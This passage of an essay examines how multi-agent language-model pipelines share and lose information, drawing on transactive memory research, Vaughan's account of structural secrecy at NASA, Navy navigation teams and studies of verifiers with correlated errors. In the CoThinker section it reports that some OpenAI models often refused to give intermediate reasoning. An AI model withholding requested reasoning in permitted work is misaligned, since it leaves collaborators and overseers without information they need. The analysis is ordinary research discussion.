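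Another experiment in TeamBench shows how hard it is to learn a good directory. The researchers assigned three models to three roles in all 27 possible ways and ran each team on 25 tasks. The best assignment in one set of runs was a poor guide to the next, because rankings from different random seeds had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28, and 28.9% of the results for a given team and task changed between pass and fail. Over three seeds, one mixed team passed 26.7% of its runs and a team with the same company's model in every role passed 22.7%, a difference of three runs out of 75. The mixed team also cost about half as much, which is a better reason to prefer it than its pass rate.

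A router that learned from results like these could easily record luck as expertise. Kim and colleagues recognize this and rely on averages over many teams instead of exact rankings. In those averages, the choice of executor and verifier mattered more than the choice of planner.

### Systems that use the theory by name

Several recent systems for language models borrow Wegner's term "transactive memory", but some only give their agents a shared store. We can tell the difference by imagining that one agent is removed. If the others lose access to what it knew, they had been relying on that agent and needed some way to know to ask it. If they lose nothing, its knowledge was already in the shared store.

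*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (MATM) describes a system that is mainly a shared store. Kim, He and colleagues (2026) collected records of successful runs by many different models, each record listing an agent's observations and actions, and cut them into pieces of up to five steps. When an agent working on a new task asks for help, the system compares the agent's task, recent steps and current situation with the situations in the store, and returns the steps that followed in the best match.

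They tested MATM with 34 models on two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, agents carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Their success rate rose from 47.1% without the store to 55.1% with it, and to 64.3% when a reranker chose among the top 20 matches. In WebArena, where agents use realistic websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 20.5%, equivalent to two more successes in the 88 test tasks. None of the three rerankers raised it further.

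These results are good evidence that models can reuse one another's experience, at least in household tasks. They are less informative about transactive memory, because removing an agent that had contributed records would not affect the others' access to those records. An agent using the store never contacts another agent or has to learn what that agent is good at.

The rerankers contain MATM's closest equivalent to a directory. They predict how much a record will help, using 44 features that include the benchmark scores of the model that produced it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a way to learn which producers to trust. But a producer's general ability was a poor guide to its usefulness. The correlation between how much stronger the producer was than the user and how much its records helped was at most 0.09 and not statistically significant. The number of records a model had contributed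 was also a poor guide. In ALFWorld, 31 of the 34 producers together supplied only 1.4% of the store but 31.8% of the records that agents retrieved. A directory that favored the strongest models, or those that had contributed the most records, would have overlooked many useful records.

LLMA-Mem comes closer to the theory because it explicitly stores who knows what. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for teams of agents that work through a long series of tasks. It stores records of past tasks, general procedures drawn from them, and a profile of each agent. The profile lists the agent's specialties, estimated skill at each type of task, history with other agents, and overall success rate. The system also records which teams suit which tasks. It updates these statistics after every task and uses them to divide up work.

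Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem with four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. Their main measure combines the quality of the result with the quality of communication, on a 100-point scale. LLMA-Mem scored between 0.27 and 5.92 points higher than the same team without memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and area. The exception was a Qwen model on research tasks, which scored 0.59 points lower with LLMA-Mem. When two other memory systems were included in the comparison, LLMA-Mem came first in eight of the 12 combinations.

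Most of these gains are small, and we cannot tell how much the profiles contributed, because no experiment removed the profiles while keeping the other memories. The researchers' published prompt templates have places for past tasks and procedures but not for the profiles. The agents may also have learned some of who does what from the procedures. In one procedure, the first agent should create the initial code immediately, and the second should coordinate with the first before adding features. The system had recorded 24 successes and 22 failures for this procedure.

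The experiments show that sharing everything is not always best. On coding tasks with one Qwen model, agents scored 49.43 with private memories, 48.62 with a common store, and 46.92 when they shared only procedures and team statistics. Wu and colleagues suggest that a procedure learned in one role can mislead an agent in another. The results fit Wegner's idea that group members benefit from remembering different things, although the score differences are small and come from one model and one type of task.

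A third system, CoThinker, includes an expertise directory in its shared notes. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoThinker as a way to keep language models from having to handle too much information at once. In its usual form, six agents, each instructed to think in a different style, work on the same problem for three rounds. After each round, a manager model summarizes what each agent contributed, what the group agrees on and what it has yet to settle. Every agent receives this summary before the next round.

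Shang and colleagues tested CoThinker with and without the summary on a set of mathematics problems:

| Model | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.87 | 76.41 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 55.97 | 62.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.15 | 58.37 |

The summary helped the Qwen model and hurt both OpenAI models. The researchers found that the OpenAI models often refused to give their intermediate reasoning, which left the manager with little to summarize. They recommend building the summary from final answers instead.

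The test switched the whole summary on or off, so it cannot separate the effect of the directory from that of the shared conclusions. The directory also has little to record, because all six agents are the same model working on the same problem. An entry such as "Agent A found three inconsistencies" describes what an agent did in the last round rather than what it is expert in. A separate component, not the directory, decides whose messages an agent reads. It usually picks the messages most similar to the agent's own, and sometimes picks at random.

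### Keeping a directory up to date

An old objection to transactive memory as a practical tool is that someone has to maintain the directory of who knows what. According to Sundaresan, who cites a 2008 review by Peltokorpi, people stop updating it as their workload grows, the entries become outdated, and the group abandons it. Sundaresan thinks this is the main reason such systems have not spread beyond small, stable teams.

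One reply is that software can keep the profiles up to date. Some companies have long used systems that search emails and documents to infer who is an expert, so nobody has to fill in a profile. LLMA-Mem updates its profiles after every task, and Hivemind has each assistant send the others a new list of its subjects every day. This upkeep takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's willingness to do it, so the objection applies less to pipelines than to people.

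Automatic updates keep current only the parts of an entry that they cover. Hivemind's daily update sends names and descriptions based on how a user's notes are organized. It does not refresh the more detailed descriptions, which come from reading the notes and date from when two users first connect. The query about the compound registry succeeded because of these detailed descriptions. If the colleague's notes later moved on to another subject, the daily update might miss the change.

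Entries can also be wrong even when they are updated often. A developer can revise a tool's description every day and still exaggerate what the tool does, and a success rate is only as accurate as the method used to judge success. If LLMA-Mem relied on verifiers like those in TeamBench, it could regularly record failures as successes. Sundaresan acknowledges a similar limit, that a directory can identify whom to ask but can't guarantee the answer.

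Hivemind does pass the test of removing a member, because each user's notes stay on that user's own system and become unavailable when it is offline. Sundaresan has so far tried it only on a single machine, with three invented users and invented notes. All nine checks succeeded, which shows that the design can work but not whether its directory would stay accurate over months of real use.

### Knowing more or finding more

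A good directory helps a component find a missing fact. In the interaction example, the component can then work out the warning and put it in the answer. The directory does not usually add to what the components know together about the world. The pipeline in that example has distributed knowledge of the danger whether or not the orchestrator knows that the index exists.

Some directory entries are exceptions because they are themselves evidence. Suppose again that the manufacturer may have changed brand A's formula since the index was last updated, so the three components no longer have distributed knowledge of the danger. If the directory records that the index receives every formula change on the day it happens, this doubt disappears. The system then knows more, because the directory has supplied a fact that none of the three components had. Allocation can also increase what a system knows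 over time by sending new information to a component that will keep it.

Philosophers who disagree about group knowledge would also disagree about how much a directory matters. On Bird's account, a working directory could make stored facts accessible and so turn them into something the pipeline knows. Lackey could reply that an orchestrator that knows where to find a fact is only in a position to know it, and doesn't know it until it looks. For Hiller and Randall, a false tool description could deprive a pipeline of knowledge even if every stored fact stayed the same, just as the broken computer deprives the police department of knowledge.

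A complete directory would also let an orchestrator detect when no component has a fact. It could then ask the doctor or decline to answer, instead of reporting that it found no conflict. But if the directory is incomplete, the orchestrator can't tell whether a fact is missing from the system or only from the directory. If the index's description doesn't mention ingredients, the orchestrator might ask the doctor what brand A contains even though the index has the answer.

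## Structural secrecy in organizations and in pipelines

An orchestrator that skips a component because its directory is incomplete gets no sign of the omission. People in large organizations are often in the same position. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one case in detail, the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

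Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them, NASA launched at 36°F, and a joint failed.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan uses **structural secrecy** to mean the way an organization's structure, including its relations with regulators, keeps people from knowing or understanding what happens in it, even if nobody is hiding anything. She calls it individual secrecy when a manager withholds a report on purpose, and argues that people wrongly accused NASA's managers of this.

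Structural secrecy also differs from ignorance, where nobody has the information. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that in the *Challenger* case, engineers had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion. Changing who talked to whom would not have produced those data. Ordinary loss is harder to distinguish from structural secrecy. If page 3 of a fax fails to arrive, the recipient can see the gap in the page numbers and ask for the page.

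### What happened to the O-ring evidence

Each joint had two O-rings, the second as a backup. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought it did. He wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In this case, the division into separate units was enough to keep the objection from the company that could have changed the design.

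In 1980 NASA rated the joint "1R", meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a redundant part. According to the text accompanying the rating, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. When the Commission asked Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, about this text, he said he would have rated the joint a plain 1. NASA dropped the R in December 1982. Until then, anyone who saw only the rating would have assumed the joint had a working backup, without learning of this doubt.

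Evidence was also dropped as briefings moved up the hierarchy. Before each flight, the boosters went through up to five briefings at Marshall and a final one at headquarters, according to the Presidential Commission. The shuttle's second flight, in 1981, caused the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in that type of joint, but the final briefing for the next flight left it out. In the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly describes three briefings in February 1985, each to a higher board, after hot gas had blown past a seal on a flight launched in cold weather. Each board cut and refined the material, and NASA managers insisted that he soften his view that the cold was responsible. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's finding that Jesse Moore, who headed the final review, did not know that the booster project manager,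 Lawrence Mulloy, had imposed launch constraints because of the erosion and then waived them.

NASA had designed these reviews to prevent such gaps, and outsiders challenged the engineers aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and Vaughan points out that reviewers had so much paperwork that they had to rely on what each specialist group told them. Rules that require people to share more information can leave them knowing less, because they stop reading it. Specialization also limited what people knew the night before the launch, when some engineers with relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently.

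NASA's rules about evidence made things worse. Its engineers trusted numbers, and Boisjoly had none to show how much the cold mattered. He could say only that it was "away from goodness". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observes that engineers usually had to prove that a launch was safe, but this time managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe.

Better evidence existed in the records of earlier flights. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature and damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. The Presidential Commission printed two plots, one of only the flights with O-ring damage and one of all flights. The first plot cannot show whether damage was rarer in warm weather, because it omits the flights without damage. Before the accident, NASA knew of the correlation at most in the sense that a court might treat a bank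 as having the combined knowledge of its employees.

The launch discussion took place by telephone between three sites. Thiokol's representatives left the line to confer and returned with their recommendation reversed. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke, and people on the call could not tell from the silence whether everyone agreed. According to Vaughan, people at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and those engineers did not know that the others had been expecting the launch to be stopped.

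### Columbia, and the view that managers knew the risk

Vaughan's larger argument is about the **normalization of deviance**, in which people gradually accept as normal what they once treated as a warning. NASA's engineers had not expected any O-ring damage. Each time it occurred, they analyzed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and used that decision as the standard for judging the next incident. Structural secrecy helps explain why nobody outside the group stopped them.

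The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers presented a computer analysis that applied a model 400 times outside its validated limits, and they described the analysis as incomplete and uncertain. A manager condensed the presentation into a short spoken briefing for the team in charge of the mission that omitted the uncertainties.

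The Board's chapter comparing the two accidents follows Vaughan closely. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how she testified to the Board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that the comparison chapter is largely her work. The chapter therefore provides a second well-documented case, but not independent confirmation of her theory.

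The rival view is that managers knew the risk and took it to protect the schedule. NASA depended partly on income from launching commercial satellites. Mulloy reacted to the proposed temperature limit by asking, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" A Thiokol executive told the managers present to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette.

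Vaughan replies that the actions the Commission called violations followed NASA's rules. She also says that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the discussion expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The Board adds that NASA's reviews had declared each flight safe, whereas someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die.

This is a convincing account of what most participants believed, but a less convincing defense of every manager. Rules can permit someone to leave a worry out of a briefing, so following them doesn't prove good faith. If Boisjoly's account is right, managers deliberately had his warning toned down. The O-ring history probably involved some individual secrecy as well as structural secrecy. Moore would have received a reassuring briefing whether or not anyone withheld information deliberately.

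### When the receiver cannot tell

The fax and the telephone conference suggest a criterion for separating structural secrecy from ordinary loss. With the fax, the recipient can tell that something is missing. In the conference, people at the other sites could not. Let M be the message that a receiver gets, and let D mean that something relevant has dropped out on the way. In the strictest case,

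P(M | D) = P(M | not D),

so the message is equally likely whether or not anything relevant is missing. It follows from Bayes' rule that P(D | M) = P(D). If a pipeline drops a needed correction in 2% of its runs, even a perfect reasoner that read the remaining passages would still put the chance at 2%.

This resembles a definition from computer science. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) says roughly that one agent keeps a secret from another if the second cannot rule out any possibility for the first one's behavior or state. Our criterion is narrower, because it concerns only whether something relevant is missing. Neither depends on anyone's intentions, so to distinguish structural secrecy from deliberate concealment we still have to ask whether someone meant to hide the information.

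Three kinds of handover in the dose example can meet the criterion. The last row of the table adds a component that summarizes the old guideline for the generator.

| Handover | Nothing relevant missing | Something relevant missing | What the receiver gets in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | The 45 rejected passages are useless | One of the 45 is the correction | The same five passages |
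| Verdict | The verifier's confidence is 98% | The verifier's confidence is 60% | "Approved" |
| Summary | The guideline recommends 10 mg | The guideline recommends 10 mg but says the dose is under review | "The recommended dose is 10 mg" |

The ranked list works like NASA's series of briefings, in which each board saw only what the board below it had kept. The generator's instructions may state that the reranker rejects 45 passages in every run, but this doesn't indicate whether any of the rejected passages mattered in this run.

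The verdict resembles the 1R rating. Suppose the verifier approves 100 drafts, half with 60% confidence and half with 98%, and these figures are accurate. About 20 answers in the first half should be wrong, and about one in the second. A doctor who saw the figures could check the 50 doubtful drafts and find about 20 of the 21 errors. A doctor who saw only "approved" would have to pick 50 at random and would find about ten or eleven.

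The summary lost information in the same way that the engineers' doubts about *Columbia* were lost. Some poor summaries still reveal that something is missing. The summary that reduced a patient's list of tumors to "multiple metastases" left out the details, but a reader could tell that they existed. Similarly, when a tool times out and returns an error, the orchestrator can call it again. If the tool returned "no interaction found" instead, the orchestrator would have no reason to do so.

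Pipelines can also have rules about evidence. A prompt that restricts the generator to the supplied passages excludes what the generator learned in training, much as NASA's demand for numbers excluded Boisjoly's judgment. The doctor would read "10 mg" even if the generator had learned the new dose.

Our criterion excludes some of what Vaughan counts as structural secrecy. She includes specialized language among its sources. Some of the engineers who signed off on the *Columbia* analysis had trouble understanding it, but they could tell that they were missing something, so by our criterion this was an ordinary loss that they failed to pursue.

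Engineers can test whether the generator could notice that an earlier stage lost a correction by running the pipeline with and without the correction in its store and comparing the generator's two prompts. If the prompts are identical, the generator cannot detect whether the store contained the correction, however capable it is. This test is separate from the earlier calculations, which measure how often a stage loses information.

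### Where the analogy fails

Thiokol's engineers later testified that management's authority had intimidated them. A reranker cannot be intimidated, so encouraging dissent would not bring back the correction. In groups of language models, a majority view does sometimes suppress a minority one, but developers can change that by rewriting the prompts, which is much easier than changing how people feel about their employer.

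Components also don't respond to production pressure. Developers may limit the generator to five passages to save time or money, but the limit has the same effect on a quiet day as on a busy one. At NASA, pressure changed what people considered an acceptable risk. Normalization of deviance also requires some memory of earlier cases. The pipeline in the dose example keeps nothing between runs, so using outdated guidelines in one run cannot make it more likely to accept them in the next.

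Organizations and pipelines also leave different records. Vaughan worked from interviews and more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, but no document could fully capture the facial expressions that people on the telephone never saw. An engineer with a complete trace of a pipeline could find a lost correction the same day, though too late for the generator to use it in that run.

### The people around the pipeline

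The analogy is stronger for the people who build and run a pipeline, since they do have careers and deadlines. Suppose one team owns the retriever and reranker, another the generator, and a third the verifier. In the dose example, the retrieval team sees that all five passages were about the right drug, the generator team sees an answer that agrees with its passages, and the verifier team sees an approval. Every record looks good, but none shows whether the answer matches current guidance.

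These teams could also normalize a defect. If the search team finds an obsolete guideline in 1% of prompts and no doctor complains, it may decide that 1% is acceptable, and later that 2% is too. The lack of complaints is poor evidence, because a doctor who reads "10 mg" can't tell that a correction exists. All this is an inference from NASA's history. There seems to be a lack of evidence on how teams that own separate components share information.

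The closest work concerns the laboratories that develop AI models. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September, compare them with the organizations behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure** makes people who urge caution prove their case.
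- **False assurance from prior success** treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps safety information from the people with authority to act on it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves companies to judge themselves.

They argue that all four are present in AI laboratories. On structural secrecy, they point out that safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, and that testers may document a problem without the authority to change a decision.

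They acknowledge that their evidence is suggestive at best. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen in a company that was learning. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' actions, which would suggest that the company is normalizing deviance. Nobody has yet settled the question with this test. The claims are also about companies, so they provide no evidence that a reranker or verifier conceals anything.

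### What it costs to pass more on

Forwarding everything would recreate the problem of NASA's unread paperwork, because the 45 rejected passages could add as many as 27,000 tokens to the generator's prompt. A list of their titles and dates, at perhaps 20 tokens per passage, would add only 900. In the dose example, the list would include a 2026 correction for the right drug, so even a generator that cannot search could output a warning that a newer document exists.

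It takes less work to require a field for newer or conflicting documents, filled in with "found", "none found" or "not checked". Without "not checked", a component that never searched would give the same report as one that searched and found nothing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticizes managers in both accidents for not polling the participants or seeking out dissent. Asking each of Thiokol's engineers directly would have made it harder to mistake silence for agreement. But if the field contains "not checked" on every run, people will soon ignore it, and someone will have to do the check.

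Warnings also take time to check. Suppose the reranker drops a needed correction for 20 of 1,000 questions, and an automatic warning appears for 18 of these and for 10% of the other 980. The doctors get 116 warnings, of which 98 are false. At two minutes each, they spend nearly four hours on them, or about 13 minutes for every dropped correction they find. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce this to about three minutes. Spending 13 minutes to find a dropped correction may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but doctors who find that about five in six warnings are false may stop reading them.

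Barkett and colleagues recommend that human organizations document safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver. Each objection then stays open until someone answers it, so it can't be lost unnoticed in a summary. This also creates work, and the Board found NASA's problem-tracking systems overloaded or underused even after the post-*Challenger* reforms. A team adopting the rule would therefore need to limit it to objections that could change a decision.

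Teams can learn a good deal from a small sample of complete traces if it includes runs nobody complained about. Reviewing only complaints repeats the mistake of the plot that left out every undamaged flight. A random sample would also let teams count how often the reranker rejects a newer document on the same drug, including when the answer happened to be right.

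## What a component needs in order to detect another's error

Reviewing traces reveals an error only after a doctor has read the answer, but navigation teams catch most of their errors sooner. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams at work on several Navy ships and made recordings on three. The teams made surprisingly many errors but detected and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so someone who saw only the final positions would have thought errors were rare.

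The study gives no counts, and its "virtually all" cannot account for errors that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed. It is therefore better evidence of how a team catches errors than of how many it misses.

### How navigation teams catch errors

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error:

- **Access**: the detector can observe the mistaken action or some sign of it.
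- **Knowledge or expectation**: the detector knows how the process works or what result to expect.
- **Attention**: the detector monitors the work and compares it with that expectation.
- **Perspective**: the detector thinks about the work in a way that makes this kind of error noticeable.

The plotter, who draws the bearings on the chart, is well placed to meet all four. Two bearings are enough to fix the ship's position, but the plotter always draws a third line, and the three lines form a small triangle. A wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. If the landmark is one nautical mile away, reporting a bearing of 073 as 074 moves the line by about 35 yards, which is easy to miss. Reporting it as 037 moves the line by nearly 1,200 yards. The plotter has to look at the triangle to do the job, but the triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong.

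The triangle is also a less reliable check when all three bearings share an error. The sights on both sides of the ship depend on the same gyrocompass, so if the compass is off by five degrees, every bearing is too. A shared error usually makes the triangle larger as well. But if the ship and the three landmarks happen to lie on one circle, the three wrong lines still meet at a single point, and the plotter sees no sign that the position is wrong.

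The bearing takers have the best access to their own readings, yet they often miss errors in them. Seifert and Hutchins describe them as "meter readers" who report three digits without thinking about direction. If they did think about it, they would realize that a lighthouse to the east cannot bear 270. The gyrocompass shows only part of the circle of directions, so Seifert and Hutchins suggest adding a picture of the full circle to it. But they see a risk that people who know roughly what number to expect may misread the scale to fit.

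Crew members also catch errors by watching and listening to each other. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 paper by Hutchins, they often help with one another's tasks, so the real division of labor differs greatly from the official one. A wider horizon of observation, which lets each member see and hear more of the others' work, exposes more errors but also creates more distraction. Under a heavy workload, people make more errors and have less attention for noticing other people's.

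Some ships have an **evaluator**, a qualified navigator who monitors the work and checks whether the result fits the world outside, but takes no part in the calculations. This leaves the team with one fewer skilled person to do the calculations, and the evaluator often detects an error later than someone checking during the calculation would.

Navigators move through jobs in the same order that the data does, so an error in a bearing passes to people who have taken bearings themselves. They can often tell both that something is wrong and how the error arose.

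In one case, a novice had to work out how far west a ship could go and still return to harbor by 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbor. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbor. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that the ship could not keep going west until it got there. If the ship was one hour out, for example, it had three hours to spare and could spend half of them going farther:

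(4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 hours west, then 2.5 hours back.

The novice had worked out how far the ship could travel in four hours, which is an easier problem. Someone who recognizes this can explain the mistake, but a person who has never done the calculation might only be able to tell him to try again.

### What the verifier in the dose example lacks

In the dose example, the verifier approves "10 mg" after comparing it with the five passages that the generator used. It is much less able than the plotter to detect an error.

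| Condition | Plotter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Receives one more bearing than a fix requires | Receives the draft and the five passages that misled the generator |
| Knowledge or expectation | Has taken bearings, and expects the lines to nearly meet | Has no information about what the reranker rejected or which errors rerankers tend to make |
| Attention | Has to look at the triangle to finish the job | Compares the draft with the passages, as its prompt instructs |
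| Perspective | Turns digits back into directions | Treats the passages as correct, as the generator does |

We could improve the last three conditions by rewriting the prompt. We could warn the verifier that rerankers sometimes drop newer documents, and tell it to look for signs that a passage is out of date. But if the five passages contain no such signs, a better prompt cannot reveal the correction. Unless the verifier learned the new dose in training, it needs access to another source.

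Adding more verifiers with the same five passages would not help either. Suppose each verifier misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, two verifiers both miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Now suppose that a share b of all errors lies in a blind spot common to every verifier, and that each verifier misses any other error with probability m. The chance that k verifiers all miss an error is then

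b + (1 − b)mᵏ.

The table shows this chance for different values of b, with m chosen so that each verifier alone still misses 20%.

| Number of verifiers | No shared blind spot (b = 0) | Half of each verifier's misses shared (b = 0.1) | All misses shared (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 20% |

An engineer who tested each verifier separately would get 20% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the engineer would have to check whether the verifiers miss the same errors.

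Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, is more optimistic about networks of people and language models that criticize each other. In his model, true statements predominate even if each false claim has only a small chance of being reviewed. But reviewers cannot detect an error in a blind spot they all share, no matter how many of them there are.

### Checking with and without new evidence

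Several recent experiments vary the evidence available to a checker. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 1,738 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The claims came from AI-written answers to questions in Japanese. The metric, macro-F1, gives the three labels equal weight, and random guessing would score about 0.31. The table gives results for four of the models, all of which were given the date when the researchers collected the evidence.

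| Model | No evidence | The deciding passage | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.707 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.521 |

Evidence helped every model, even when the model had to find the relevant page among several. But the researchers always included the deciding passage in the extracts, so the experiment does not test what happens when a search misses it.

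All six models were also less accurate at judging claims that directly answered the question than at judging supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three of the models. The dose in our example directly answers the question, so a verifier's average accuracy could overstate how well it checks the most important part of the answer.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models with real web searches on 6,137 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, but the Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited a page. Models built for longer reasoning were not consistently better than ordinary ones. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model scored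 0.03 lower.

The best score rose to 0.90 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models could copy them, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the comparison suggests that for factual claims like these, finding the right source helps a checker more than thinking longer without it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine search with language models, notes that a checker that searches for evidence is limited by the quality of its retriever. In the dose example, a verifier that repeated the original search with the same retriever and reranker would get the same five passages. Searching for the draft's claim that the recommended dose is 10 mg might favor the old guideline. A search for the newest documents about the drug would be more likely to find the correction.

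A component can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen model to check 293 claims from three datasets. They first gave it small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, but accuracy ranged from 65% to 81% across the datasets.

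The system wrongly reported insufficient evidence for 34 claims that the annotators had settled. In 33 of these cases, the model had received all the evidence the annotators considered necessary. It abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it produced a verdict, but automatic rules overturned it.

When the researchers searched the full collections instead, including about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model run more searches did not recover the loss. These results come from one small model and claims that the researchers had already used during development, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. They do show that many of a verifier's errors can remain after its access improves.

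### Checking with a different model

A verifier can also be a different model from the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models on nine sets of problems covering logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. One model solved each problem, and a verifier judged whether the solution was correct. The verifier was the same model, a different model from the same family, or a model from another family.

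The researchers measured how much a verifier would help if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12) = 84%,

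a gain of 14 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, the share is only 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.24), or about 72%, and the gain shrinks to about two points.

Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a verifier in another family. A verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

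These results support using a different model as the verifier, but the gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The dose question is factual, and its answer changed recently, so a different model would help only if it had learned the new dose or could look it up.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, rather than the 33% expected from random choice among them. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

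Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often than others, but that more accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used as the standard for grading others, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated, because any error they shared with the grading model was marked correct.

Some of this agreement may come from unusually tempting wrong options or from mistakes in the answer key. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would catch the first one's error.

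*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because two forecasters who both give a 60% chance will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

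We can estimate what correlations of this size would mean for verifiers. If two verifiers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses have a correlation r, they both miss

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two verifiers each miss 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.2, both will miss about 7% of errors. At a correlation of 0.77, the average in the forecasting study, both will miss about 16%, so the second verifier adds little. Forecasting errors may not be a good guide to verification errors, so engineers would need to measure the correlation for their own verifiers.

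### The costs of checking

More verifiers catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Suppose three independent verifiers each miss 20% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct drafts. If any one of them can block an answer, only 0.8% of errors get through, but the system rejects 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of its correct drafts. If two of the three must object, the system rejects only 0.7% of correct drafts, but 10.4% of errors get through. The first rule might suit a pipeline that recommends doses, if someone is available to review the rejected drafts.

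Pavlíček and colleagues studied a fact-checking system whose rules raised many false alarms. The rules replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if, for example, the model had not identified a passage that supported it. On one dataset of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, slightly below the 66% that calling every claim false would have scored.

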